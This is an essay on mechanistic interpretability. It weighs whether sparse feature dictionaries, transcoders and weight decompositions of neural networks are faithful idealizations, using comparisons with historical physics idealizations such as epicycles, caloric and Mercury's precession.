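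Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a small example in which a transcoder gets the method wrong. The original network takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, using two neurons for each entry:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Each entry xᵢ of the input is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. If xᵢ is 0.7, the first neuron outputs 0.7 and the second outputs 0. If xᵢ is −0.7, the outputs are swapped. Olah trained a transcoder to predict y from x, with a penalty that approximately counts the active latents. The transcoder learned almost exactly the same two units for each entry.

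Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear over and over. When p made up 5 percent of the data, the transcoder acquired a latent that responded to p and produced p as its output:

p × ReLU(λ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b)

With λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, the latent has the value 1 on p and outputs the correct answer. On (1, 0, 0, …) it is off, since 1 − 2 is negative. The ordinary latents for the first three entries have shifted so that they are inactive on p. The transcoder therefore uses one active latent on p instead of three, which lowers the sparsity penalty. Olah found that such latents form when an input is repeated and training rewards sparsity, and that how strongly they form depends on the product of the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty.

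The original network has no unit for p and processes it one entry at a time, like any other input. If the network had memorized p, the transcoder's latent for p would have been a faithful description of its computation. But the transcoder's output on p is correct in both cases, so an error node would not show whether the network had memorized p.

A small change to the input reveals the difference between the transcoder and the original network. Suppose the second entry of p drops from 1 to 0.9 while the ordinary latents stay off. The original network returns 1, 0.9 and 1 for the first three entries. The memorizing latent's value falls to 0.9, so the transcoder, in which every output depends on every input, returns 0.9 for all three.

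Olah's proposed repair uses this difference. The Jacobian of a layer is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the first three entries at p, the two tables are

| | Original: x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Transcoder: x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Jacobian matching adds the sum of the squared differences between the tables, here 6, to the training loss. Calculating whole tables for a real layer would take a lot of computation, so Olah compares how the layer and the transcoder respond to a random change in the input, which gives the same penalty on average. With this penalty, the memorizing latent disappeared, though the latents for the three entries were still slightly inaccurate.

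Olah presents all this as preliminary and names two difficulties. A transcoder can satisfy the new penalty with latents that have large weights but are barely active, which affect the Jacobian and little else. Matching the Jacobian perfectly may also be undesirable in a network with superposition. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also represent other features, the Jacobian contains one large effect for that feature and nine small ones for the others, and a good description should leave out the small ones. So researchers must decide how much of the Jacobian to ignore, as they do with the residual.

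### Faithfulness and simplicity

Olah divides complaints about SAEs and transcoders into those about mechanistic faithfulness, or whether the description captures the network's mechanism, and those about simplicity, or whether the description could be simpler. If a network represents a variable on a curve and a transcoder covers the curve accurately with hundreds of separate latents, the description is long and hard to read, but it may still capture the mechanism. Olah thinks this kind of complexity makes the network harder to understand, while unfaithfulness undermines the purpose of the field.

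The distinction matters for idealization because the error can be small with either kind of problem. Suppose a student replaces the frictionless formula for the block on a slope with a table of measured accelerations. At 2 degrees the table is exact and the formula is far off. But the formula is still an idealization of how the block moves, because it correctly includes gravity as the cause and the student can improve it by adding friction. The table only records the motion, so it gives no cause and can't be used at unmeasured angles.

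A memorizing latent is an entry in a lookup table. A transcoder with many such latents could still usefully summarize a layer's behavior on familiar text, but calling it an idealization would not make it an account of the layer's mechanism. A transcoder that uses too many latents to cover a curve is more plausibly an account of that mechanism.

Olah gives a reason to expect that transcoders stay fairly close to the network's own computation. Each transcoder has to reproduce the true output of its layer, and two sorting algorithms whose memory had to match after every step would probably be the same algorithm. This constraint limits how much the computations can differ across layers but not within a layer, so it doesn't help with the absolute-value network, which has only one. The problem also occurs in real language models, where Ameisen and colleagues measured mismatched responses to perturbations.

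### Taking the weights apart

A more direct way to target the computation is to decompose the weights that carry it out. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) argues that training writes a network's mechanisms into its weights, so researchers should look for them there. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made this approach more practical by using very simple pieces and learning to predict which of them matter for a given input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the approach to an entire small language model with a method called VPD.

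VPD writes each table of weights W as a sum:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece measures how far the input extends along a direction v and writes that amount along a direction u. The remainder Δ makes up any difference between the sum of the pieces and the original weights. For every input, a second network predicts which pieces are needed. Training reduces the number of pieces predicted to be needed, while requiring the model's output to stay the same when any combination of the others is wholly or partly removed. There are too many combinations to check, so VPD samples some at random and searches for the ones that change the output most. This is close to Sullivan's elimination rule, but applied to parts of the weights instead of parts of the input.

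The requirement blocks the kind of cheating that Olah found. Suppose a layer copies two-dimensional inputs unchanged, so two pieces, one for each axis, are enough for every input. A decomposition could lower the number of pieces needed for the input (1, 1) by adding a third piece that reads and writes along the diagonal, and marking only that piece as needed. The third piece copies (1, 1) correctly by itself, but if the other two stay on, the output is (2, 2). The remainder Δ would cancel the excess, but VPD requires that Δ be removable too, so the decomposition fails.

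In the language model, which has four layers and 67 million weights, VPD found about 10,000 pieces in use, with an average of 205 needed at each position in the text. Making eight times as many pieces available to VPD left the number in use almost unchanged, whereas transcoders used nearly all their available latents. VPD also decomposed attention, which SAEs and transcoders have handled poorly. One pair of pieces made the model attend to recent tokens, and that pair was spread over several heads, the units into which attention is divided.

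The results are much weaker on completeness. With only the needed pieces switched on, the model predicts text about as well as it did after 12 percent of its training. A long enough search also finds removals that damage the predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues measured a divergence between the original and altered predictions of 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320, where zero means the predictions are identical. They also tested editing on a case chosen to be easy, rewriting one piece so that the model turned emoticons into surprised faces. Even there, fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. The pieces do not yet form an algorithm that can run without the original network.

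Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a decomposition should survive every possible removal. Unused weights have tiny effects on the output, and a search over removals can find combinations in which those effects add up. They think a description that omits these weights is still mostly faithful, and that being much shorter usually justifies the inaccuracy. Such a description deliberately misstates the computation for a stated purpose, so it fits the definition of an idealization better than anything in an ordinary dictionary does. Nobody knows how robust it needs to be.

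VPD also makes assumptions. In an online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a reader asked whether the method depends on each piece mattering for only a few tokens. A developer replied that the two pieces for recent tokens are needed almost everywhere, but conceded that VPD would have trouble separating many mechanisms in one layer if all were always in use.

Later tests don't yet support the developers' judgment that the approach is more or less ready for larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied VPD to one table of weights in each of three models. They measured interpretability by asking a language model to find the odd one out among five text examples, where guessing gives 0.20. VPD scored 0.37 on GPT-2 small, but only 0.20 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.22 on the 8-billion-weight Qwen3. Their own method, ASPD, scored 0.68, 0.62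 and 0.57. On Qwen3, removing the pieces ASPD linked to a chosen feature was 6.7 times as well targeted as removing random pieces, while removing VPD's pieces was no better targeted than random.

Cao and colleagues argue that a table of weights can be split in many ways, and that the weights alone don't show which split the network uses. ASPD chooses a split by learning a sparse dictionary of activations alongside the pieces of the weights, and it switches each piece on only when a particular latent is active. It also drops the requirement that unneeded pieces be removable in any combination, because that requirement gave mixed or worse scores. ASPD's pieces are therefore easier to interpret, but they depend on the same preference for sparse latents that would lead a dictionary to describe the animal network's fifty numbers with latents for giraffes and elephants.

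## Idealizations that physical science kept and ones it gave up

No readable account of a network's computation exists, so nobody can check a dictionary against one. Physicists have often been in a similar position, using a description they knew or suspected was false before they had the theory that would correct it. They still use some of these descriptions and have abandoned others. The differences between the two groups may suggest what will happen to linear sparse features.

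### Gases, fluids and infinite samples

Johannes van der Waals corrected the ideal gas law in 1873, when scientists still disputed whether molecules existed, as Dove recounts for the American Physical Society. Montelius, presenting van der Waals's Nobel Prize in 1910, credited him with tracing the law's failures at fairly high pressures partly to the space molecules take up. Chemists kept the ideal law because they could tell from his equation when it was safe to use.

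The standard equations for the flow of fluids treat air and water as continuous, with a density and a velocity at every point. By about 1910 nearly all physicists accepted atoms and so knew this was false, but engineers still design pipes and aircraft with these equations. The molecular theory of gases also gives the error. In air at sea level, a molecule travels an average distance λ of about 0.068 micrometers between collisions. Gas slips slightly along the wall of a tube of diameter D, so the flow exceeds the continuum prediction by a factor of about

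1 + 8λ/D

The excess is 0.005 percent in a tube 1 centimeter wide and about 5 percent in one 10 micrometers wide. Below a micrometer, the correction is so large that the formula itself no longer works. An engineer can calculate all this before building the tube.

The third surviving idealization is an infinitely large sample. Statistical mechanics derives the properties of a substance from its molecules by adding up one term for each state the molecules could be in. Each term changes smoothly with temperature, so the total does too if the number of molecules is finite. But physicists usually define phase transitions, such as melting and boiling, by a sudden jump or an infinite value in some quantity. To get one, they let the number of molecules go to infinity, although *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions* (2011) notes that most systems have no well-defined limit of this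 kind.

Philosophers disagree about whether physicists need the limit of an infinite sample to explain phase transitions. In *Expanding the Scope of Explanatory Idealization*, Wayne follows Robert Batterman in holding that physicists can't remove the limit bit by bit, and that it is nevertheless essential to their explanations. Jeremy Butterfield replies in *Less is Different* (2011) that the limit is mathematically convenient and gives empirically correct results, so nobody has to believe in an infinite sample. On his view, the striking behavior already appears in large finite samples. Some physicists have also developed theories of phase transitions that don't use the limit.

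A rough calculation supports Butterfield on the size of the error. Suppose a sample of N water molecules is always either entirely ice or entirely liquid. Given the heat that ice absorbs when it melts, the chance that the sample is liquid rises from 10 to 90 percent over about 450/N degrees Celsius. For 1,000 molecules, that range is about half a degree. For a third of a gram of water, or 10²² molecules, it is less than a billionth of a billionth of a degree. Wayne is right that no finite sample, however large, has a true jump. But physicists can calculate how far a real sample is from having one, and for an ice cube the difference is too small to measure.

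### Circles and vibrating molecules

From antiquity until the early seventeenth century, astronomers tried to describe the planets' paths using uniform motion in circles. Where one circle did not fit, they added smaller circles that turned on the larger ones. Johannes Kepler gave up this approach after a circular orbit for Mars missed Tycho Brahe's observations by 8 arcminutes, about a quarter of the Moon's apparent width. The circle was nearly the right shape, since the orbit of Mars is only 0.4 percent narrower than it is long. The assumption of uniform speed was much less accurate, because Mars moves about 20 percent faster when it is closest to the sun than when it is farthest away.

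Adding more circles could always have reduced the error, because a sum of enough uniform circular motions approximates any smooth closed path as closely as one likes, whatever causes the motion. A good fit was therefore poor evidence that the planets were really moving in circles, and nobody could observe the added circles separately.

Some astronomers used the circles only for calculation, but others believed that the heavens had to move that way. Weatherall (2025), in *Spacetime Models for Cosmology*, calls a similar attitude Platonic idealization, in which the modeler decides beforehand what a system ought to be like and treats any mismatch as a fault in the world.

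Nineteenth-century physicists met a different problem in the equipartition theorem, which gives every independent way a molecule can store energy the same average share. If a molecule has f of these, the ratio of the gas's heat capacity at constant pressure to that at constant volume is

γ = 1 + 2/f

A molecule of two atoms has three degrees of freedom for movement through space and two for rotation, which gives a heat capacity ratio γ of 1.40. If the atoms also vibrate, there are two more, and γ falls to 1.29. The observed value for nitrogen and oxygen is close to 1.40. Physicists could match it by assuming that the molecules are rigid, but the light that gases emit suggested that molecules do vibrate, and nobody could explain why the vibrations took no share of the energy.

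Quantum theory explained why. A molecule can take up vibrational energy only in steps, and for nitrogen at room temperature one step is about 11 times the typical thermal energy. So vibration contributes only about 0.2 percent of its classical share at 27 °C, but about 79 percent at 1,700 °C. Chlorine vibrates more slowly, so even at room temperature its γ is about 1.33, a value neither classical count predicts.

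Physicists gave up equipartition as a general law, but they still use it at high temperatures, where they know from quantum theory that the error is small. Similarly, astronomers still use circular orbits in rough calculations because they know how far each planet's orbit departs from a circle. Scientists accepted both descriptions as idealizations only after better theories had replaced them.

### Why caloric is a different case

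Critics of an idealization sometimes compare it to caloric, a weightless fluid that could not be created or destroyed. Many scientists around 1800 thought heat was this fluid. The theory's successes included Pierre-Simon Laplace's correction of Newton's value for the speed of sound, which had been about 15 percent too low. In the 1840s, James Joule's experiments showed that mechanical work produces heat in a fixed proportion, so heat could not be such a fluid.

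Most supporters of caloric believed it existed, so it was a hypothesis in Mäki's sense, not an idealization. When the evidence went against it, they could not reply that they had never meant it literally. But some of the calculations are still correct. For example, treating heat as a conserved quantity gives the right final temperature, 50 °C, when a kilogram of water at 80 °C is mixed with a kilogram at 20 °C, because almost no work is done in the mixing.

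Researchers who believe that a network is literally made of one-dimensional features are in the same position as supporters of caloric, who believed that heat was a real fluid. The rejection of caloric gives these researchers a reason for caution, but it is little evidence of how long an idealization can last when its users already know it is false.

### Neptune and Vulcan

In the early nineteenth century, Uranus drifted from the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. Urbain Le Verrier worked out where an unknown planet would have to be to cause the drift. In 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune on his first night of searching, within a degree of the predicted position.

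Weatherall uses this as the main example of what George Smith calls Newtonian idealization. In a Galilean idealization, scientists usually know what they are leaving out, such as air resistance. In a Newtonian one, they calculate precisely how a system would behave if it contained only what they know about, here the sun and seven planets. Any discrepancy between the calculation and observation then points to something they don't know about.

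By 1859 Le Verrier had found a second discrepancy. The long axis of Mercury's elliptical orbit turns by about 575 arcseconds a century, and the pull of the other planets accounts for about 532. To explain the remaining 43 (his own figure was slightly lower), he proposed another unknown planet, or a group of asteroids, closer to the sun. Astronomers named the planet Vulcan and searched for it for decades. Several people reported seeing it, but nobody could confirm it existed.

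In 1894 Asaph Hall showed that gravity would give the right answer if it weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. He had chosen that number to fit Mercury, and later work on the Moon's motion ruled it out. In 1915 Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity gave the extra turn per orbit, in radians, as

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

G is the gravitational constant, M is the sun's mass, c is the speed of light, and a and e are the size and eccentricity of Mercury's orbit. Astronomers already had values for all of them. The result is 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ radians per orbit, which adds up to 43 arcseconds over the 415 orbits Mercury makes in a century.

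Newton's theory accounted for about 93 percent of the turning of Mercury's orbit, which would look like an excellent score for a feature dictionary. Astronomers could not tell from the remainder's small size that the theory itself was wrong. Le Verrier's methods did not distinguish Mercury's case from that of Uranus, since he proposed an unseen planet to explain both. Astronomers could tell the cases apart because they could look for each planet independently of the anomaly it was supposed to explain.

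### What the survivors have in common

The idealizations that lasted suggest four criteria:

1. Users know the conditions under which the description works.
2. They can calculate its error from a better theory.
3. They can account for the residual with more of the kinds of thing the description already contains, such as another planet.
4. They can explain why a false description gives good answers.

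An idealization can meet the second criterion even if small corrections can't turn the false model into the true one. Wayne shows this with Galileo's pendulum. If air resistance grows with the square of the pendulum's speed, the usual method of adding small corrections produces terms that grow without limit, so its predictions fail over long times. Physicists get accurate answers by assuming from the start that the pendulum keeps swinging while its amplitude and phase change slowly. Wayne objects that this assumption comes from observation rather than from the theory, so even Galileo's example is not fully correctable in McMullin's sense. But the error is still calculable, and physicists have kept the ideal pendulum.

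The third criterion needs the same restriction as McMullin's argument about corrections. Adding a circle or planet counts in a description's favor only if there is evidence for it besides the better fit.

These criteria come from five cases whose outcomes were already known, so they do not establish a rule. Five coin tosses would have a 1 in 32 chance of reproducing the split between kept and abandoned, and someone looking for criteria afterward can try many. The criteria also have exceptions. Émile Clapeyron wrote down a version of the ideal gas law in 1834, and scientists used it for almost four decades before van der Waals offered a theory of its errors, so a description that fails the criteria today may simply be new.

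### How far linear features meet the criteria

Users of feature dictionaries know only roughly where the dictionaries work. One approach is to train them on a narrower range of text. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs on 195,000 medical questions and answers, using layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models. At the same sparsity, these dictionaries explained about 15 to 20 percent more of the variance than general-purpose ones. The comparison favors the medical dictionaries, since 183,000 of the examples came from a single collection of exam questions. The result shows that a dictionary can have a better domain than "all text", but not how to find the limits of that domain without testing.

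The nearest thing to λ/D is a measure of how curved the activations are. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) studied 844 public SAEs covering all 68 layers of the same two models. They measured the shape of the cloud of activations at each layer without using the SAEs. Two of these measurements, dimension and curvature, predicted how quickly reconstruction error falls as dictionaries grow, even for held-out blocks of layers. Formulas based only on a layer's depth did worse. But these measurements describe a whole layer, so they don't give the error for a particular sentence, whereas an engineer can use λ/D for a particular tube.

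Physicists can derive the slip of a gas or Mercury's 43 arcseconds from a better theory, but nobody can yet derive a dictionary's residual that way. Zaher and colleagues made a start with 150 artificial surfaces. The number of dimensions mainly determined how fast the error fell as they added latents. Curvature best predicted the error that remained in the largest dictionary, but alone it accounted for only about half of the variation in that error.

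Linear features may work because activations are sparse sums of nearly perpendicular directions, which a suitable method can provably recover. But they could also work without that structure, because a dictionary with enough directions can approximate a curved representation, much as enough circles can approximate an ellipse.

### Missing latents or the wrong unit

The missing features may be like Neptune, because networks contain far more information than any dictionary captures. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah notes that a dictionary with 13 million features had some for San Francisco's neighborhoods, while Claude also had information about individual coffee shops and street intersections. He estimates that at least a hundred times as many features remain to be found. Many could be so rare that no feasible dictionary would include them. Unlike Vulcan, these missing features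 have independent support, since anyone can ask Claude about the coffee shops.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) turned this idea into a theory with predictions. It assumes that every activation is an exact sparse sum, and proves that a larger dictionary then recovers more of the features, starting with the most common. The guarantee is weak, because if a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of features guaranteed to be recovered is proportional only to the square root of the dictionary's size. In simulations, dictionaries recovered many more.

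They tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70 percent of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. Between 26 and 59 percent matched across dictionaries trained on different collections of text. General features, such as "starts with *a*", were easiest to find in the largest dictionaries. This is encouraging because Chanin and colleagues had found more absorption in larger dictionaries.

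A representation could be curved even if every direction in a small dictionary has a close match in a larger one. Suppose a network represents a variable as a position on a circle, and a dictionary covers the circle with 8 evenly spaced latents, one active at a time. The average squared error is 5 percent of the activation's squared length. With 80 latents, the error falls to 0.05 percent, and each of the original 8 directions has a close match among the 80. On a ten-dimensional surface, spacing the latents ten times more finely would take about ten billion times as many.

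Peng and colleagues also ran a stricter test that compared when latents are active. On the circle, each new latent covers a tenth of an old one's arc, so the correlation between them would be about 0.3, below the 0.7 required for a match. Yet 60 to 66 percent of latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries passed this test at every larger size. This is good evidence that many latents are not just pieces of a curve. It is less informative about the latents that failed, or about the activations inside a model that is writing text.

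The argument for the Mercury comparison rests on the part of the residual that adding latents hardly reduces. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that this part did shrink somewhat outside the middle layers, so it is not a fixed limit everywhere. O'Neill and colleagues found that their medical dictionaries left a smaller residual, with a larger share of it nonlinear, as one would expect if specializing had filled in missing latents but left another problem untouched. Zaher and colleagues do not know whether the curvature-related error they describe would remain in an infinitely large dictionary.

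Independent evidence also supports curved units. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found smooth curves and surfaces for ages, temperatures, days and colors in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the model's predictions changed smoothly. SAEs tended to spread each curve or surface over many overlapping latents. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that geometric objects, not only directions, should be basic units of interpretability.

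*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) builds dictionaries with such units. Each unit is a block of several directions. The dictionary uses only a few blocks at a time but leaves the values inside an active block free, so one block of two directions can reconstruct every point on the circle exactly. On artificial data made from circles, spheres and similar shapes, blocks recovered 93 to 97 percent of each shape's variance, compared with about 53 percent for an ordinary SAE. Those data were built to suit blocks, so the results on DINOv3, a real image model, matter more. Blocks gave a shorter description of its activations than single directions did, and most concepts took up two to four dimensions.

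If blocks should replace directions, the change would be smaller than the one needed to explain Mercury's orbit. It would be more like Kepler's step from circles to ellipses, which kept the planets going around the sun, because an activation would still be a sum of a few parts. Olah similarly says that most existing methods could adapt to features with several dimensions, but that researchers would be "back to the drawing board" if features do not add together or scale with intensity.

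Present evidence suggests that the residual comes partly from missing latents, as the errors in Uranus's predicted orbit came from the undiscovered Neptune, and partly from using the wrong unit. Missing latents explain much of what larger dictionaries pick up. The claim that every feature is one-dimensional will probably survive, like uniform circular motion, as an approximation for the features it suits. The evidence does not yet justify giving up the assumption that features add. A more decisive test would be to train block dictionaries on the middle layers of a language model and see whether the persistent part of the error falls without a longer description. Predicting the size of that error from the measured curvature, with no constant chosen to make it fit, would be the equivalent of Einstein's calculation of the precession of Mercury's orbit.

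## When an idealization stops describing the network's real structure

Like circular orbits, feature dictionaries could remain useful for calculation after researchers stop believing that networks contain the features they list.

Philosophers disagree about when the predictive success of a model with false assumptions justifies belief in the things it names. Scientific realists think it often does. Instrumentalists treat the model as a calculating device and draw no conclusion about what exists. For a dictionary, the disputed things are the variables that the network supposedly uses, not the latents, which clearly exist because anyone can print out their directions.

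Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that "feature" can mean either the part of a network that carries information, which philosophers call the vehicle, or what that part stands for, its content. A latent labeled "Monday" may have the right content, because the activation stands for Monday, but the wrong vehicle, because the network doesn't represent Monday along its own line.

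### Believing what the success depends on

Selective realists believe some parts of a successful model and not others. To decide which parts to believe, Saatsi (2015) proposes in *Models, Idealisations, and Realism* that we vary the model's false assumptions, check which versions still predict correctly, and believe what those versions have in common.

In Saatsi's example, a model represents a system as four points, each connected to the other three. The real system has six points, each connected to three others. Suppose the laws of nature make the system's behavior depend only on each point having three connections, as long as there are fewer than eight points. The model then predicts correctly even though it has the wrong number of points, because it implies a true but less specific claim, that every point has three connections.

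One objection is that any model implies some true claim if the claim is vague enough, such as "there are four points, or else whatever is really there". Saatsi replies that the laws determine which vague claims count. A model that relies on the wrong laws, such as Ptolemy's system of circles, can predict well without getting anything relevant right.

Saatsi thinks it doesn't matter whether the false assumption was deliberate or a mistake. Calling a dictionary an idealization therefore gives us no extra reason to believe in its features.

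A network's later layers can play the role of the laws, because they determine which properties of an activation affect the output. Suppose they respond only to an activation's position in a certain plane. Two dictionaries trained from different seeds may cover that plane with different directions and work equally well. A selective realist would regard the plane as real and the directions as a choice of coordinates.

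### When true and false parts can't be separated

Collin Rice denies that we can always divide a model this way. One example in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* is a model of eiders, Arctic ducks that dive for mussels. Eiders often dive most at the beginning and end of a tidal cycle, even though strong currents make diving least rewarding then. Biologists modeled a 372-minute cycle in one-minute steps. At each step a duck could rest, dive or climb onto the ice, and the biologists calculated which strategy gained the most energy. The model predicted the eiders' pattern because it included the time ducks need to digest.

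To conclude that natural selection produced this strategy, biologists typically assume an infinite population, asexual reproduction and constant selection pressures. These assumptions misdescribe selection, the proposed cause of the strategy. Biologists can't remove them because the mathematics depends on them. Rice concludes that the whole model is a distortion. The model can still show how diving depends on digestion and the tides, but its success doesn't support reading its parts literally.

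Sparsity plays a similar role in a dictionary. In the earlier example with three directions in a plane, 1.115d₁ + 0.231d₂ gives the activation (1, 0.2). But the three directions add up to zero, so we can add 1 to every latent's value and get the same activation from 2.115d₁ + 1.231d₂ + d₃. Without the preference for sparse sums, the activation doesn't determine which latents are active. If a network's own variables aren't sparse, the sparsity assumption is false, but we can't drop it and keep the list of active latents.

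However, an assumption can be indispensable to a calculation without being responsible for its success, as Saatsi says of the infinite samples in theories of phase transitions. Interpretability researchers, unlike biologists studying a duck's evolutionary past, can also change the supposed variable and run the network again. Rice's argument shows only that true and false parts may be inseparable, and an experiment can sometimes separate them.

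### Patterns that compress and predict

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, counts a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a list of every detail. A standard example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. Five cells can form a "glider", which regains its shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Someone who knows this can predict, without updating any cells, that an undisturbed glider will move 100 cells diagonally in 400 steps. On Dennett's view gliders are real, although the rule is defined only in terms of cells.

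*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) argues that a linguistic theory can describe something real in a neural network even if no built-in circuit corresponds to it. The paper supports mechanistic interpretability but questions whether it will give clear-cut answers about which algorithms are the real ones.

Compression is a weaker test than it first appears, because a fair comparison must allow both descriptions the same error. Suppose a dictionary of 4,096 latents uses 32 of them to describe an activation with 512 entries, leaving 10 percent of the variance unexplained. Identifying each latent takes 12 bits, and if its value takes 8, the description takes 640 bits. Listing all 512 entries at 8 bits each takes 4,096 bits, about six times as many, but is far more accurate. According to information theory, about 850 bits can be enough to describe the entries with the same 10 percent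 error, even if they are independent, normally distributed random numbers. At equal error, then, the dictionary saves only about a quarter of the bits, before counting the space needed to store the dictionary itself.

In philosophy, *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that data science practice undermines Dennett's reason for treating simple high-level models as compressed data. Millhouse (2021) proposes the stricter criterion that a short program must be able to translate the system's states into the pattern.

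Dennett's criterion also allows several patterns to be real at once. Williams and colleagues would accept this result, since they reject the search for one true decomposition of a network and judge decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also ask for faithfulness, which depends on how closely the activations an explanation gives at each layer match the network's own. But we can't use this standard to choose between a set of latents and a curve if both reproduce nearly the same activations, so we need to compare what happens when researchers intervene.

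### Days of the week

Plotting two unrelated features together can produce a two-dimensional shape without revealing a two-dimensional feature. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) therefore calls a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift divides it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude, for example, might be independent parts, and a dog's possible breeds are parts that are never active together. A circle is irreducible because a point's horizontal position limits its height to at most two values.

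To find such features, they grouped SAE latents with similar directions and rebuilt activations from one group at a time. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group arranged the days of the week in order around a circle. Of 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral solved 31 and Llama 3 8B solved 29. GPT-2 solved only 8, so a network can have the circle without being able to use it for this task.

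Next, they tested whether Mistral and Llama used the circle. They replaced the point for one day with the point for another and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new day's logit was 2.58 higher than the original's. When they instead used the plane found from the SAE latents, the lead was 2.01. That plane transferred better between layers. At layer 6 it produced a lead of 2.32, whereas the circle fitted at layer 8 had almost no effect there.

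The linear account is clumsy here but mostly true. The latents led Engels and colleagues to a plane that the model uses, and they call the circle linear in the sense that it lies in a flat subspace. But the account wrongly assumes that each feature is one-dimensional. For example, Mistral places "very early on Monday" on the side of Monday nearer Sunday. Separate latents can describe that point as mostly Monday and partly Sunday, but that description doesn't explain why the second day is Sunday, which is next to Monday, rather than Thursday.

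### Counting characters

When text has a fixed line width, a language model has to predict where each line ends. It reads tokens, so its input doesn't include a count of the characters used in a line. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku solves this problem, using prose they wrapped to widths between 15 and 150 characters.

Haiku's average activations for the 150 character counts form a twisting curve, and six dimensions hold 95 percent of its variance. A linear readout still accounts for 98.5 percent of the variation in the count, which makes it look as if Haiku stores the count along one direction. Ten latents cover the curve. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, for example, and another from about 45 to 65. A reconstruction from these latents follows the curve closely, with slight kinks.

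Removing the six dimensions strongly affected the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In another test, the model had used 42 characters of a 50-character line, and the next word, "aluminum", would not fit. Replacing the activation with the average for a different character count changed whether the model ended the line.

The curve helps Haiku compare the count with the line's width. Attention compares two vectors by taking their dot product. If the count and the width were single numbers, the dot product would be 2,250 for a count of 45 and a width of 50, but 9,500 for 95 and 100, even though five characters remain in both cases. If they were points on a unit circle, the dot product would be the cosine of the angle between them, so it would depend only on how many characters remain. Haiku's curve is more complicated than a circle, but one attention head rotates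 it in a similar way, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. This raises the highest cosine similarity between counts and widths from about 0.25 to nearly 1. That head alone can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so Haiku combines several heads with different offsets.

Gurnee and colleagues regard the latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. A table of interactions between count latents and width latents can also describe the rotation, but it needs many more pieces, which they call a "complexity tax". In Olah's terms, this description is faithful but not simple. Gurnee and colleagues also needed the latents to find the curve, because their first attempt without them had gone badly. After they found one rotating head, the geometry helped them correctly predict that there would be others. The linear account is again clumsy but true, though the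 network itself may not make the divisions that the ten latents' ranges suggest.

### Position stored as size

The third case is harder to reconcile with linear features. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to repeat sequences of up to nine random symbols from a set of 30. The networks read one symbol at a time and had to store the whole sequence in a single activation. The smallest network, whose activation had 48 entries, repeated 95 percent of sequences correctly, and the larger ones did better.

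The researchers then tried to change chosen symbols in the stored sequence by editing the activation. One method assumed that each position has its own linear subspace, and another that each pair of neighboring symbols does. A third assumed that a symbol has the same direction in every position and that the magnitude along that direction encodes the symbol's position. The table gives the percentage of edits that produced the intended sequence.

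| Entries in the activation | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Subspace for each pair | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Position stored as size | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The size-based code is called an onion. In a simplified version, each symbol is a tenth the size of the one before, so the network stores "c, a, b" as c + 0.1a + 0.01b. The network outputs the largest part, c, and subtracts it. It then does the same with a, which is now the largest, and finally with b. The code saves space because 30 symbols in nine positions would otherwise need 270 distinguishable directions.

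A dictionary with one latent per symbol would reconstruct this simplified activation exactly. But its user would probably interpret the values 1, 0.1 and 0.01 in the usual way, as showing that c is strongly present and b barely present, when they actually encode the symbols' order. If the sequence were "a, a, b", the latent for a would have the value 1.1, and no latent would represent either of a's positions separately.

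The linear account of position is therefore wrong for the two smallest networks, not just clumsy. But the onion representation works only for sequences that the network recalls in order or in reverse, and Csordás and colleagues did not test whether language models use it.

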